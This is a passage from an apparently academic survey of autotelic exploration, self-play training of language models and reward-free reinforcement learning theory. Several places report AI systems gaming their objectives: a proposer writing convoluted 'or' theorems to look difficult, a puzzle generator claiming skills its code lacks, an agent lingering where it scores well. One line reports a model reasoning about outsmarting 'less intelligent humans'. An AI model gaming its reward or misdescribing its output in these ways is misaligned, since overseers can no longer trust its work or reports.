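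However, this agent trained on its external goal from the start. It spent 20% of its practice in the real game, and most of the game's rewards also applied in the generated levels. The experiment does test the value of choosing goals. When the language model could only set a goal for each level, without changing the world or the starting conditions, the score fell to 42.82, barely above ordinary training. OMNI also only chooses goals. It may have helped more in Crafter because the experimenters had filled the task list with distractions, while Mitsides and colleagues did not.

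*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which also shares authors with OMNI, reports a different kind of transfer. A hyperagent is a program built around a language model that can rewrite its own code, including the part that does the rewriting. Hyperagents that had improved themselves on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots were also good at producing better programs for grading Olympiad-level mathematics. Almost all of the benefit came from better ways of making improvements, such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts. But people had set both the practice tasks and the new one, so the result doesn't show what practice on self-chosen goals would do.

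A different group ran the sort of test that OMNI lacked. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, let an agent explore without any task reward and then gave it tasks. They first collected images with Plan2Explore and asked GPT-4 which image in each pair was more interesting. From the answers, they trained a network to give any image an interestingness score. The agent's exploration reward was

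r = r_interest + β · r_disagreement

where the second term is the ensemble disagreement that Plan2Explore uses. The factor β is small in dull situations and larger in interesting ones, so the agent first goes somewhere interesting and then tries things it is uncertain about, much as in Go-Explore.

Sancaktar and colleagues tested the agent on two tasks in the dungeon game MiniHack: fetching a key to unlock a door and reach the exit, and opening a chest with a key. After 500,000 steps of exploration, they kept the world model and trained a new policy on each task. These policies learned faster than ones that started from Plan2Explore's world model or from scratch. On the door task, PPO without a world model needed about a hundred times as much practice.

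With interestingness alone and no disagreement term, the agent often carried the key to the chest and then stayed there. Standing by the chest with the key scored as interesting, and opening the chest ended the episode, so the agent had no reason to open it.

This is good evidence that a language model's judgments of what is interesting can prepare an agent for tasks that people set later. But it covers only two tasks, and both depend on keys, which GPT-4 rated highly. GPT-4 had also received a short description of the game. In a second environment, a robot at a desk, exploration worked about as well when GPT-4 wrote the description itself. However, Sancaktar and colleagues measured exploration there by how often the robot handled objects, and didn't train it on later tasks.

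### Human judgement or a formula

A program can calculate novelty, surprise and learning progress by formula, without knowing anything about people. Zhang and colleagues think such formulas will always fall short. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. An agent that maximises a novelty score may produce endless results that differ only trivially, as with the noisy television. People can recognise what is interesting without being able to define it, so Zhang and colleagues would rather use that ability than write another formula.

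Zhang and colleagues compared the language model with a formula that grouped tasks by the similarity of their descriptions and treated tasks in the same group as repeats. When the only boring tasks were numerical repeats, the formula worked as well as the language model. When they added combinations such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", the language model did significantly better. The formula tended to treat longer descriptions as more novel, although an agent that can do both parts of a combination has little left to learn.

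Other formulas for interestingness may work better. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) defends a numerical approach that counts something as interesting if the learner can expect to find shorter ways of describing it. It proves, within a formal model, that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. A learner could use that result to decide when to give up on a subject, without relying on human taste.

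Goodhart's law also applies to language models. Zhang and colleagues expect that a task generator trained to score well on a model of interestingness would eventually exploit the model's flaws, and they propose correcting the model with regular human feedback. The agent hovering by the chest is a small example of the problem, because it found a situation that scored well and stayed there.

Language models also may not closely share people's sense of what is interesting. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked 63 people and 12 models to rate mathematics problems. The models' average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings, but the models mostly failed to reproduce the range of opinion among people and agreed only weakly with people's reasons. Reasoning models' ratings of interest matched their ratings of difficulty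 almost exactly, while people's ratings of the two were less closely related. If the same were true of tasks for agents, a reasoning model would add little to OMNI, which already takes difficulty into account through learning progress.

A more fundamental objection is that a model of interestingness brings human goals into exploration that is supposed to be free of them. Sancaktar and colleagues do this on purpose. A robot at a desk could explore by moving its arm through every position, but people are more likely to ask it to open the drawer, so the researchers want it to explore the drawer. This is a sensible choice for someone building a useful robot, and it resembles the choice of goal space in the earlier robot experiments, except that the hints come from a language model instead of an engineer who knows the task.

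The drawback is that success on human tasks no longer shows that exploration works for goals in general, because human preferences influenced both the practice and the test. These preferences can also keep the agent from practicing tasks that some people want, such as arranging the silverware in one particular way, because OMNI filters out tasks of that kind.

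## Language models that write their own training problems

OMNI uses a language model to choose tasks for a separate agent, but a language model can also set tasks for itself. Programming suits this well because a computer can check the answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to write programming problems and solve them, then tested it on coding and mathematics problems it had not written.

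Absolute Zero adapts a standard way of training models to reason, which is to give a model problems with known answers and reward it for getting them right. People usually have to collect these problems, often tens of thousands, but here the model writes them all.

### Three kinds of problem

Each problem starts from a program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program might double a number and add 1, so that an input of 3 gives an output of 7. The model then has to work out whichever part is missing:

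- **Deduction:** given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it. Any input that works is correct.
- **Induction:** given a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, write the program. It must also work on pairs the model hasn't seen, so listing the known answers isn't enough.

For deduction and abduction, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. This way, the model doesn't have to work out the answer to its own problem. Python also filters out programs that crash, use unsafe packages or give different outputs on two runs.

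To judge a problem's difficulty, the model attempts it several times. If r̄ is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for having proposed the problem is

r_propose = 0 if r̄ is 0 or 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise

If the model solves a problem in 2 of 8 attempts, r̄ is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. With 6 successes the reward is 0.25, and with 0 or 8 it is 0. The reward is highest (0.875) for a problem solved once in 8 attempts, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. ULEE, by contrast, picks evenly among goals within a range of difficulty.

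The same network learns from both roles. As a solver, it receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty for a wrong or badly formatted one. Zhao and colleagues started it with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and note that it could have started without any. After that, each prompt for a new problem included a few of the model's earlier problems and an instruction to write something different.

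### Scores on outside problems

The table compares models with 7 billion parameters (7B). The coding score averages three benchmarks, the mathematics score averages six, and the overall score is the mean of the two.

| Starting model | Further training | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8,500 curated mathematics problems | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
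| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 curated mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 curated coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

The best Absolute Zero model, which started from the coding model, scored 1.8 points higher overall than any model trained on curated problems. The runner-up, trained on 57,000 mathematics problems, started from the general model. It scored 1.8 points higher than the Absolute Zero model that also started from the general model, so the choice of starting model explains part of the best model's lead.

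The improvement in mathematics is more striking, because Absolute Zero trained the two models only on code. Their mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points, while models trained on curated coding problems gained an average of only 0.65. The contrast is smaller than that average suggests, because four of the six models behind it started from a version of Qwen that already scored 37.0 in mathematics, so they had less to gain. The two that started from the coding model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than Absolute Zero's 15.2.

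Larger models benefited more. The overall score rose by 5.7 points for a 3B coding model, 10.2 for the 7B model and 13.2 for a 14B model. Llama 3.1-8B, a weaker model from a different family, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 when trained on curated problems. The Llama model also produced some worrying reasoning, including a passage about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

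Training the general model to propose better problems accounted for only 1.4 points of its 7-point improvement. When Zhao and colleagues trained it only to solve problems, while still prompting it to write them, it scored 45.4 instead of 46.8. Hiding its earlier problems from it lowered the score more, to 43.8, perhaps because it then wrote less varied ones.

### What the model already knew

The "zero" in Absolute Zero refers only to this last stage of training. The model generated its own problems and answers, but it had already learned Python, mathematics and English from text that people wrote. People also chose the three kinds of problem and the reward. The practice might therefore have taught the model something new or made it more reliable at things it could already do.

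Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) investigated this in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0%. With one attempt per problem, the average rises from 6% to 30%. With 100 attempts, the base model averages 93% and the trained model 50%, because the trained model can no longer solve the second problem.

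Chae and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in the 3B and 7B coding models. Absolute Zero did better than the base models with few attempts but worse with many. The difference with many attempts wasn't statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that the practice destroyed abilities, but there is also no sign that it added any.

They also argue formally that this kind of training can't produce solutions to which the base model gives zero probability. A language model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability, so this rules out few solutions. In practice, a model can't learn from correct answers that are too rare to turn up during training.

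Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started with random weights in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* to find out what self-generated problems can teach without inherited knowledge. One network writes programs in a minimal language that can express any computation, and another learns to predict the programs' output one byte at a time.

They considered rewarding the first network for output that was hard to predict, but adding random bytes would make any program harder without making it more useful. This is the noisy television again. They instead used, in simplified form,

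r = |g · Δθ|

where *g* is the direction in which the program's output would push the learner's weights, and Δθ is how those weights have changed over the second half of training so far. A program the learner has mastered barely pushes the weights at all, and random bytes should push them in directions unrelated to what it has been learning. Both therefore earn little.

As Cowsik and colleagues used more computing power, the learner got steadily better at predicting real text, images, speech and melodies, although it never trained on any of these. They used real data only to choose settings such as the learning rate. The learner improved much more slowly when trained on programs drawn from a fixed distribution, so adapting the problems to the learner helped here.

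This is better evidence than Absolute Zero that self-generated problems can teach general patterns from scratch. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that these patterns include copying and recursion. But predicting the next byte is very different from solving a mathematics problem, and a model trained this way would still have to learn facts about the world elsewhere.

### Why progress stalls

Absolute Zero has had many successors. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), R-Zero writes mathematical questions, and Agent0 adds tool use and treats the solver's majority answer as correct. Others use outside material, such as documents in SPICE and labelled examples in R-Few. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the central finding of this research is that such training tends to collapse unless something prevents it.

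In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that whether training collapsed depended on the filter on problems. They trained a 4B model to predict the output of Python programs it had written. Its accuracy began at about 14%. When only programs that ran and gave the same output twice were used for training, accuracy rose to between 67% and 71%, depending on the reward. Without the filter, it fell below 1% with every reward they tried.

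The failures had two causes. Solvers rewarded for giving consistent answers learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Solvers rewarded for matching Python's output failed because the training set filled up with programs whose output was ambiguous or changed from run to run. Even with a filter, accuracy fell to 0.4% when 40% of the invalid programs got through.

The filter prevented collapse, but the model still stopped improving at about training step 440. It had learned quickly for about 160 steps and then more slowly as it reused old problems. By the end, fewer than 1% of its new problems were entering training, mainly because so few were of a suitable difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest periodically adding problems from outside.

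Changing the target difficulty doesn't seem to be enough to fix this. Chae and colleagues trained Absolute Zero with a reward that R-Zero had used successfully, which is highest when the model solves a problem half the time. Under this reward, a problem solved in 2 of 8 attempts earns 0.5 instead of 0.75. Absolute Zero's accuracy fell by 2%.

One reason is that a problem can be difficult without being useful. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found this in much longer training runs on mathematical proofs. They trained a 7B model to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For each unsolved theorem, one copy of the model wrote a simpler related problem and another tried to solve it. When the reward depended only on difficulty, the first copy learned to write long, convoluted statements.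 Over 80% had conclusions joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the original theorems.

Bailey and colleagues therefore had a third copy of the model score each problem for clarity and relevance to the unsolved theorem. They multiplied this score by the difficulty reward, so a problem earned a high reward only if it did well on both. The estimated share of theorems that the model would eventually solve rose from 65.5% to 67.1%. This 1.6-point gain is small but larger than the 1.1-point uncertainty they found in such estimates.

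Showing the model the unsolved theorems mattered much more. When it wrote problems without seeing the theorems, and without the quality score, it still produced many difficult problems but did no better than a model trained only on the theorems. This seriously weakens the idea that self-set problems prepare a model for any later goal, since here they helped only when the model had already been shown the goal.

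The full method's results also suggest that self-play can do more than make models more reliable. It solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, though it had generated twice as many responses by then. It also did better than repeated sampling from the untrained model. After 6.3 million responses, the 7B model had solved more theorems than a 671B model did with four attempts at each. But the larger model made only about 13,000 attempts across the 3,323 theorems and had no chance to train on them.

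A model can also make its problems seem more varied than they are. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, an earlier system in which a language model set itself the goal of writing difficult puzzles that required particular programming skills. For 11 coding models, the puzzles were on average three times harder than those in existing benchmarks. But *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that when the system started with only three puzzles, the generator began to list skills that its code didn't require. A second language model accepted these descriptions and classified the puzzles as new kinds. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the solution code.

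### Choosing goals in simulated worlds

An agent in a simulated world often faces a huge number of goals, many of them impossible. Learning progress could help the agent choose among them, but measuring it for every goal would take far too long. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model to predict learning progress from a description of the goal.

The model estimates C(g), the probability that the agent will achieve goal *g*, and learns from the results of recent attempts. The system also keeps older versions of this estimator, so it can calculate

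LP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

If the estimate for growing a lion has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, learning progress on that goal is 0.3. An attempt at one goal also changes the estimates for similar goals, including ones the agent has never tried. The agent picks goals in proportion to their learning progress, mixed with random choices.

Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text-based world where an agent can pick up objects and grow plants and animals. The agent can't grow a lion in a scene without water, for example, because the plants at the bottom of the food chain need it. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible and only about 25 involved growing carnivores. The agent was a small language model with 248 million parameters.

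After 500,000 episodes, the MAGELLAN agent achieved at least 90% success in every category of achievable goal. Agents that chose goals at random or tracked progress on each goal separately did not. An agent whose designers had sorted the goals into groups learned faster, partly because all the impossible goals were in one group that it could easily avoid. MAGELLAN also predicted success on unseen goals fairly well, with an average error of 0.11, though the error was 0.30 for goals involving carnivores.

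Before the agent's training, its pre-trained language model's internal encodings didn't separate the kinds of goal, and keeping that model fixed during training led to poor results. So the agent learned much of what it knew about which goals were alike through its own practice. But the designers had written all the goals and the tests for success, so the agent chose among existing goals and didn't invent any.

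Other systems let the language model invent the goals. In 2023, *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* used one to suggest goals, write reward functions and describe what the agent had achieved by accident, much as hindsight relabelling does, but in words. The paper calls the language model "an imperfect model of human cultural transmission", which fairly describes how much such an agent inherits. *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Pourcel et al., 2024) had a language model write each goal as code for a reward function. A single agent then practised the goals on which it was making progress. In preliminary experiments, more of these goals were learnable than with an adapted version of OMNI-EPIC. That comparison doesn't test whether learning them helps the agent with goals set by others.

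### How people and language models choose goals

Designers of these systems often assume that language models choose goals roughly as people would. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with a game about brewing potions. It compared 175 people with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. Each model played 50 times.

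In each of 144 rounds, the player picked one of six potions and tried to guess its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. Learning some recipes helped with others. Players then took a surprise test on all six potions, plus two new ones whose recipes they could work out from the others. The test matters because a player who keeps brewing one familiar potion will succeed nearly every time without learning the rest.

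GPT-5 and Qwen succeeded more often than people when choosing their own potions, but did worse than people on the test. People succeeded in only 40% of the rounds where they chose their own potions, then in 64% of the test rounds on the same potions. Gemini was nearly perfect on the test, while Claude and Centaur did poorly throughout.

Molinaro and colleagues also measured the choices themselves:

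- **Difficulty:** people chose the easier, two-ingredient potions 61% of the time. GPT-5, Claude and Qwen chose them more often.
- **Repetition:** people picked the same potion as in the previous round 54% of the time. Most models did so more often, but Centaur did so less.
- **Variety:** people spread their choices quite evenly, with an average entropy of 1.67 out of a possible 1.79. Most models, including Gemini, had lower entropy.
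- **Position:** Gemini, Claude and Centaur tended to favour the first potion on the list, which people did not.

People also often tried ingredients in a systematic order, and no model did this to the same extent. Runs of the same model varied much less than people did. Asking models to reason step by step narrowed the gap between GPT-5's and Qwen's performance on their own goals and on the test, but mostly left GPT-5's choice of goals unchanged. Telling models to act like the human participants, who were university students, had little effect.

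The game is small, and GPT-5 used its minimal reasoning setting in the main experiment. Gemini's results suggest that some of the differences from people may disappear in better models. But the text format doesn't fully explain the differences, since GPT-5.4 also differed from people when it played the original game on a screen. Molinaro and colleagues note that copying human choices isn't always desirable. The more worrying result for agents that must prepare for other people's goals is that two of the models neglected potions they would later need.

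### Thirty hours without a task

*Is this machine playing?* tests what more capable agents learn when nobody gives them a task. Thirteen agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Their instructions described them as curious and easily bored but didn't suggest any activity. The island and the agents' working context reset every hour, so only what they wrote in their files lasted.

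The agents built towers, climbed hills, ran experiments and invented games. The researchers then gave each one an hour on each of four goals and compared them with 13 agents that had never seen the island. When asked to build as many five-block towers as possible, eight of the experienced agents and two of the new ones built more than two. The experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the new agents, and were better at throwing a block onto it from the ground. Experience made little difference to how tall a tower the agents could build.

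Many of the activities, such as bowling, basketball and copying the constellations, clearly came from human culture. But the agents couldn't have read about the physics of this island, because it was new. They had to discover, for example, that throwing the rock hard enough creates extra cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this from one agent's files, the number of towers it built fell from six to two, while its scores on the other goals stayed the same. Six agents also found that a block goes much higher if they throw it while jumping, which the island's designers hadn't known.

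This is unusually direct evidence that what agents learn from self-chosen activity can help them with goals set by others. But one group had 30 extra hours, so the comparison doesn't show that free play is better than spending those hours practising the four tasks. The agents' notes could also mislead them. One agent had written that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should build towers by throwing them. When the researchers deleted this false note, its towers got taller.

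## What can be proved about exploring before the reward is known

Each experiment so far tested agents on a limited set of later goals, so we don't know how they would have done on others. When an environment has few enough states to list, researchers can prove results that hold for every reward.

To do well on every reward, an agent has to collect enough experience to work out what any reward would require, then turn that experience into a good policy once the reward arrives. An agent can succeed at the first step and fail at the second. In the kitchen, for example, DIAYN used LEXA's explorer and still scored zero.

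### One exploration phase for every reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) proves that an agent can explore any finite environment well enough to prepare for every reward function. The environment has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The agent first explores for a number of episodes without any reward. It then receives a reward function that gives between 0 and 1 per step, and must compute a policy from its records alone. Whatever the reward function, the policy's expected total reward must be within ε of the best possible.

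Their algorithm explores in steps 1 to 3 and plans in steps 4 and 5:

1. For every state *s* and step *h*, make up a reward that pays 1 for being in *s* at step *h* and nothing otherwise. Train on it for a fixed number of episodes with a standard algorithm, and save the policies this produces.
2. Alter each saved policy so that it acts at random when it reaches *s* at step *h*. This way, the data will include every action.
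3. Run policies picked at random from the whole collection, and record what happens.
4. Estimate the environment's behaviour by counting. If an action in one state led to a certain other state in 30 of 40 recorded cases, the estimated probability is 0.75.
5. Once the reward arrives, compute the best policy for the estimated environment.

In the first step, the agent works through every goal of the form "be in state *s* at step *h*", which is a systematic form of autotelic practice.

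Some states may be so hard to reach that no agent could collect much data on them. The agent can ignore a state at a given step if every policy reaches it at that step with probability below δ = ε/(2SH²). Reaching an ignored state can lose the agent at most H points, and there are SH combinations of state and step, so ignoring all such states lowers the expected score by at most SH · δ · H = ε/2.

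The algorithm needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms and a term that matters less as ε shrinks. Jin and colleagues also proved that any algorithm needs at least about H²S²A/ε², so theirs is close to optimal in everything except H. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) raises this minimum to about H³S²A/ε² for environments whose rules may change from step to step, which matches what an algorithm from 2021 already achieves.

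For a single reward known in advance, learning takes about H³SA/ε² episodes. With 100 states and 4 actions, S²A is 40,000 and SA is 400, so preparing for every reward takes 100 times as many episodes. If episodes last 10 steps and ε is 0.2, that means a billion episodes for every reward and 10 million for one. Both formulas leave out constants, so the ratio is more informative than the totals. Beyond roughly 100 tasks, preparing for every reward would take fewer episodes than learning each task from scratch.

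The extra factor of S arises because the agent must be ready for any reward. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 rooms, all equally likely. After 100 tries, the agent has probably seen about 63 of them. If a reward gives 1 point in the first 50 rooms, the agent's estimate of its chances will usually be within 10 percentage points of the true 50%. But someone could look at the agent's records and write a reward that gives a point only in the 63 rooms it has seen. The agent would expect to earn the point every time, although its true chance is 63%. To rule out all such errors, it needs an accurate estimate of the whole distribution of outcomes, which takes about S times as much data.

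People who set tasks rarely design them around gaps in an agent's data. For a list of rewards fixed before exploration starts, *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) removes the factor of S from the amount of data needed, even though the agent explores without seeing the rewards. The length of the list must be polynomial in S, A and H. At high accuracy, exploring without a reward therefore takes almost no extra data, unless the agent must be guaranteed to do well on every conceivable reward.

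This saving is unproven at lower accuracy. Ridel and Cohen's improved bound has a second term, H⁴S²A/ε. In the example with 100 states, this term is 200 times larger than the first when ε is 0.2, and it is smaller than the first only when ε is below 0.001.

Simpler ways of exploring also have guarantees, but weaker ones. Jin and colleagues analysed an agent that earns a reward only in situations it has rarely tried, much like an agent with a novelty bonus. It eventually covers the environment, but its bound grows with H¹¹. They also obtained a bound that grows with S⁵ for an earlier method that spreads its visits as evenly as possible.

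### Environments too large to list

These bounds assume that the agent can tell all the states apart and visit the important ones many times. Even the row of 40 bits that Andrychowicz and colleagues used has over a trillion states, so S² is more than 10²⁴. In an environment that large, an agent has to generalize from states it has seen to states it hasn't.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that this can work if the agent is given *d* features of each state and action, and both the probabilities of the next state and the rewards are weighted sums of those features. About d³H⁶/ε² episodes are then enough. With 10 features and the same H and ε as before, that is 25 billion episodes, which is more than the billion for 100 states but would be the same for a trillion states.

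The features have to describe how the environment behaves. Wang and colleagues showed that with features that can express only the total future reward under the best policy, exploring without a reward can take an exponential number of episodes, even if nothing in the environment is random. An agent that knows the reward needs only a polynomial number in the same environments.

This difficulty disappears if the agent can query a simulator for the result of any action in any state. Go-Explore has part of this ability because it can load a saved game to restart from any state it has already reached. The objection that real robots can't load a saved game is therefore important, because they lack an ability that reduces the difficulty.

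*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the positive results to a broad class of nonlinear functions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to design exploration for such functions as a partly open question.

### Why a set of skills is not enough

In all these results, the agent still has to compute a new policy for each reward. It could avoid this by learning a set of skills in advance and picking the best one once it knows the reward. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proved that a large family of skill-discovery methods, including DIAYN, generally can't provide a good enough set.

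An invented example with three states shows why. An agent starts in a hall between two rooms and can go left, go right or wait. Once it enters a room, it stays there. Waiting keeps it in the hall 75% of the time, and otherwise it slips into one of the rooms at random. With a discount factor of 0.8, it divides its discounted time like this:

| Policy | Hall | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
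| Go left | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Go right | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each row is a point in space, and the three points are the corners of a triangle. Policies that mix the three actions lie on its edges or inside it. A policy's reward is a weighted sum of the entries in its row, so for any reward function, at least one corner has the maximum reward. Each corner is also the best policy for some reward function. For example, waiting is best if only the hall gives reward.

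These skill-discovery methods maximise the mutual information between the skill and the states it visits, which is the average over skills of

Σ ρ(s | z) log₂(ρ(s | z) / ρ(s))

Here ρ(s | z) is the share of time skill *z* spends in state *s*, and ρ(s) is the average share over all skills. If the agent uses "go left" and "go right" equally often, the average is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and the mutual information is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.4) = 0.8 bits. Adding "wait" as a third equally likely skill reduces this to 0.6 bits, because waiting is easy to confuse with the other two. Mutual information is therefore highest when the agent never waits. If a later task rewards the agent for being in the hall, its best skill will spend 20% of the time there, while waiting would have spent 50%.

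Barring certain coincidences in the geometry, these methods find at most S different skills, while there can be as many as A^S corners. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is at most 100 skills for up to 10⁶⁰ corners. Giving the agent more skill numbers wouldn't help, because the extra skills would be duplicates.

The policies that Jin and colleagues use for exploration don't necessarily include the best policy for a later reward either, though they can be excellent for collecting data. Eysenbach and colleagues give a small example in which practising every combination of one state and one action never produces the best policy for a reward given in either of two states.

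The skills are still the best starting point for further learning in one restricted sense. Eysenbach and colleagues imagine an agent that starts with some distribution of time over states, ρ, and adapts to a new one, ρ′. They add the reward it misses to a cost for changing its behaviour:

Σ ρ′(s) log(ρ′(s) / ρ(s))

The starting point with the lowest total for the worst possible reward is the average over the learned skills, which is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) in the example. By this measure, it is 0.8 bits away from each of "go left" and "go right" but only 0.32 bits away from "wait", although none of the learned skills waits.

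But this assumes that the agent can move from one distribution of states to another in a single exact step. Real agents change the weights of a network, and they would have to explore to find out how each change affects which states they visit. The guarantee is also for the worst-case reward, so a different starting point may be better if some tasks are known to be more likely than others. It gives little reason to expect good results from ordinary fine-tuning, and the skill methods in URLB did lag behind the others when fine-tuned.

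### Forward-backward representations

In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) tried to store a good policy for every reward in a compact form. They use the fact that once an agent knows where a policy will take it, it can evaluate that policy under a new reward with simple arithmetic. Suppose the hall gives a reward of 1 and the left room gives 0.5. Using the table, the average reward per step is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 for going left and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 for waiting, so waiting is slightly better.

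A complete table would need a row for every policy and a column for every state. A forward-backward representation compresses it into two learned functions, each outputting *d* numbers. The backward function B(s′) describes a state as a destination. The forward function F(s, a, z) describes where the agent will go if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows policy *z*. Their dot product, F(s, a, z) · B(s′), approximates how often the agent will visit s′ in future, relative to how common s′ is in the training data.

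The method has three stages:

1. Train F and B on recorded experience, using randomly chosen values of *z*. Each one stands for a made-up reward.
2. When the real reward *r* arrives, average r(s)B(s) over the recorded states. The result, z_r, identifies the policy to use.
3. In each state, take the action with the highest value of F(s, a, z_r) · z_r.

This meets the strict definition of zero-shot, since the second stage requires only an average. Touati and Ollivier proved that if F and B are exact, the resulting policy is optimal for any bounded reward. If the predictions from F and B are off by ε on average, the loss is at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. When γ is 0.99, this bound is 300ε times the largest reward.

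In Ms. Pac-Man and with a simulated robot arm, the method matched agents trained specifically to reach goals when *d* was large enough. It also handled requests that those agents can't, such as going to the nearer of two targets. To request this, the user adds the two targets' B vectors. The evidence for these requests comes from example runs rather than success rates.

The guarantee covers only objectives that are sums of rewards. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) points out that other objectives may require random behaviour, which the standard method can miss. Dividing time equally between two rooms is one such objective.

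### How large the representation has to be

The exactness the theorem requires is very hard to achieve. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that it requires *d* to be at least the number of state-action combinations. With 100 states and 4 actions, *d* must be at least 400, and for a robot with continuous positions, it must be infinite.

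If *d* is smaller than the number of combinations, part of the reward is lost. A reward function for 400 combinations consists of 400 numbers, and if *d* is 100, the agent has to compress them into 100. Many different rewards then produce the same z_r, so the agent can't tell them apart. Some nonzero rewards produce a z_r of zero, as if there were no reward. Zheng and colleagues proved that for some rewards, the errors in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large.

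This result concerns the rewards the method handles worst, and the compression may still preserve the rewards people care about. Touati and Ollivier expected the method to learn smooth, long-range rewards first and blur local details. In a small maze with *d* = 25, their agent often stopped right next to its goal. About 100 numbers were enough for navigation in Ms. Pac-Man, even though the game has a huge number of possible screens.

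Training may also fail to find the right representation even if one exists. F predicts where a policy will go and also determines that policy, so the prediction target changes as the agent learns. Zheng and colleagues showed that the standard proof of convergence therefore doesn't apply, though they didn't prove that the training never converges. They then trained the method in a three-state environment much like the hall and its two rooms, except that waiting always works. After 100,000 training steps, the error in its predictions of future visits had levelled off at about 0.04 instead of falling to zero.

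Their alternative, one-step FB, learns only where the policy that collected the data would go. When given a reward, the agent picks the action that would be best if it followed that policy afterwards. One-step FB's errors fell below one ten-millionth within 40,000 steps, but it had an easier target, so the two errors are not directly comparable.

This shortcut can lead to bad choices. Suppose a prize worth 2 is across a narrow bridge, and the policy that collected the data has a 10% chance of falling off at each of ten steps. It gets across only 35% of the time, so crossing seems to be worth 0.7. One-step FB would choose a safe prize worth 1, even if a careful agent could cross every time.

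Nonetheless, one-step FB had a higher average score than the original method in eight of ten groups of tasks. With a simulated four-legged robot, it scored 645 and the original scored 246. Most of the other differences were small. Both methods did badly at moving a cube, scoring 3 and 2, while a method based on distances between states scored 30. The method that is optimal in theory is therefore not necessarily better in practice.

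### Sorting the methods, and what the evidence covers

Di Ventura and colleagues sort zero-shot methods by what they learn and by whether they practise on made-up rewards. Direct methods learn the value of each action for a given reward, while compositional methods learn something else, such as future visits, and combine it with the reward afterwards.

| | Practises on made-up rewards | Learns without any rewards |
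|---|---|---|
| Direct | Goal-conditioned policies | Impossible |
| Compositional | Forward-backward representations | One-step FB; successor features with a stored set of policies |

Successor features predict how much of certain quantities, such as speed or energy use, a policy will accumulate. If a reward is a weighted sum of these quantities, an agent can use the predictions to compare its stored policies.

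The classification shows that a method that learns without any rewards can guarantee an optimal policy only if it searches through policies once the reward is given. Forward-backward representations avoid this search by training on made-up rewards. One-step FB also avoids it, but doesn't guarantee an optimal policy.

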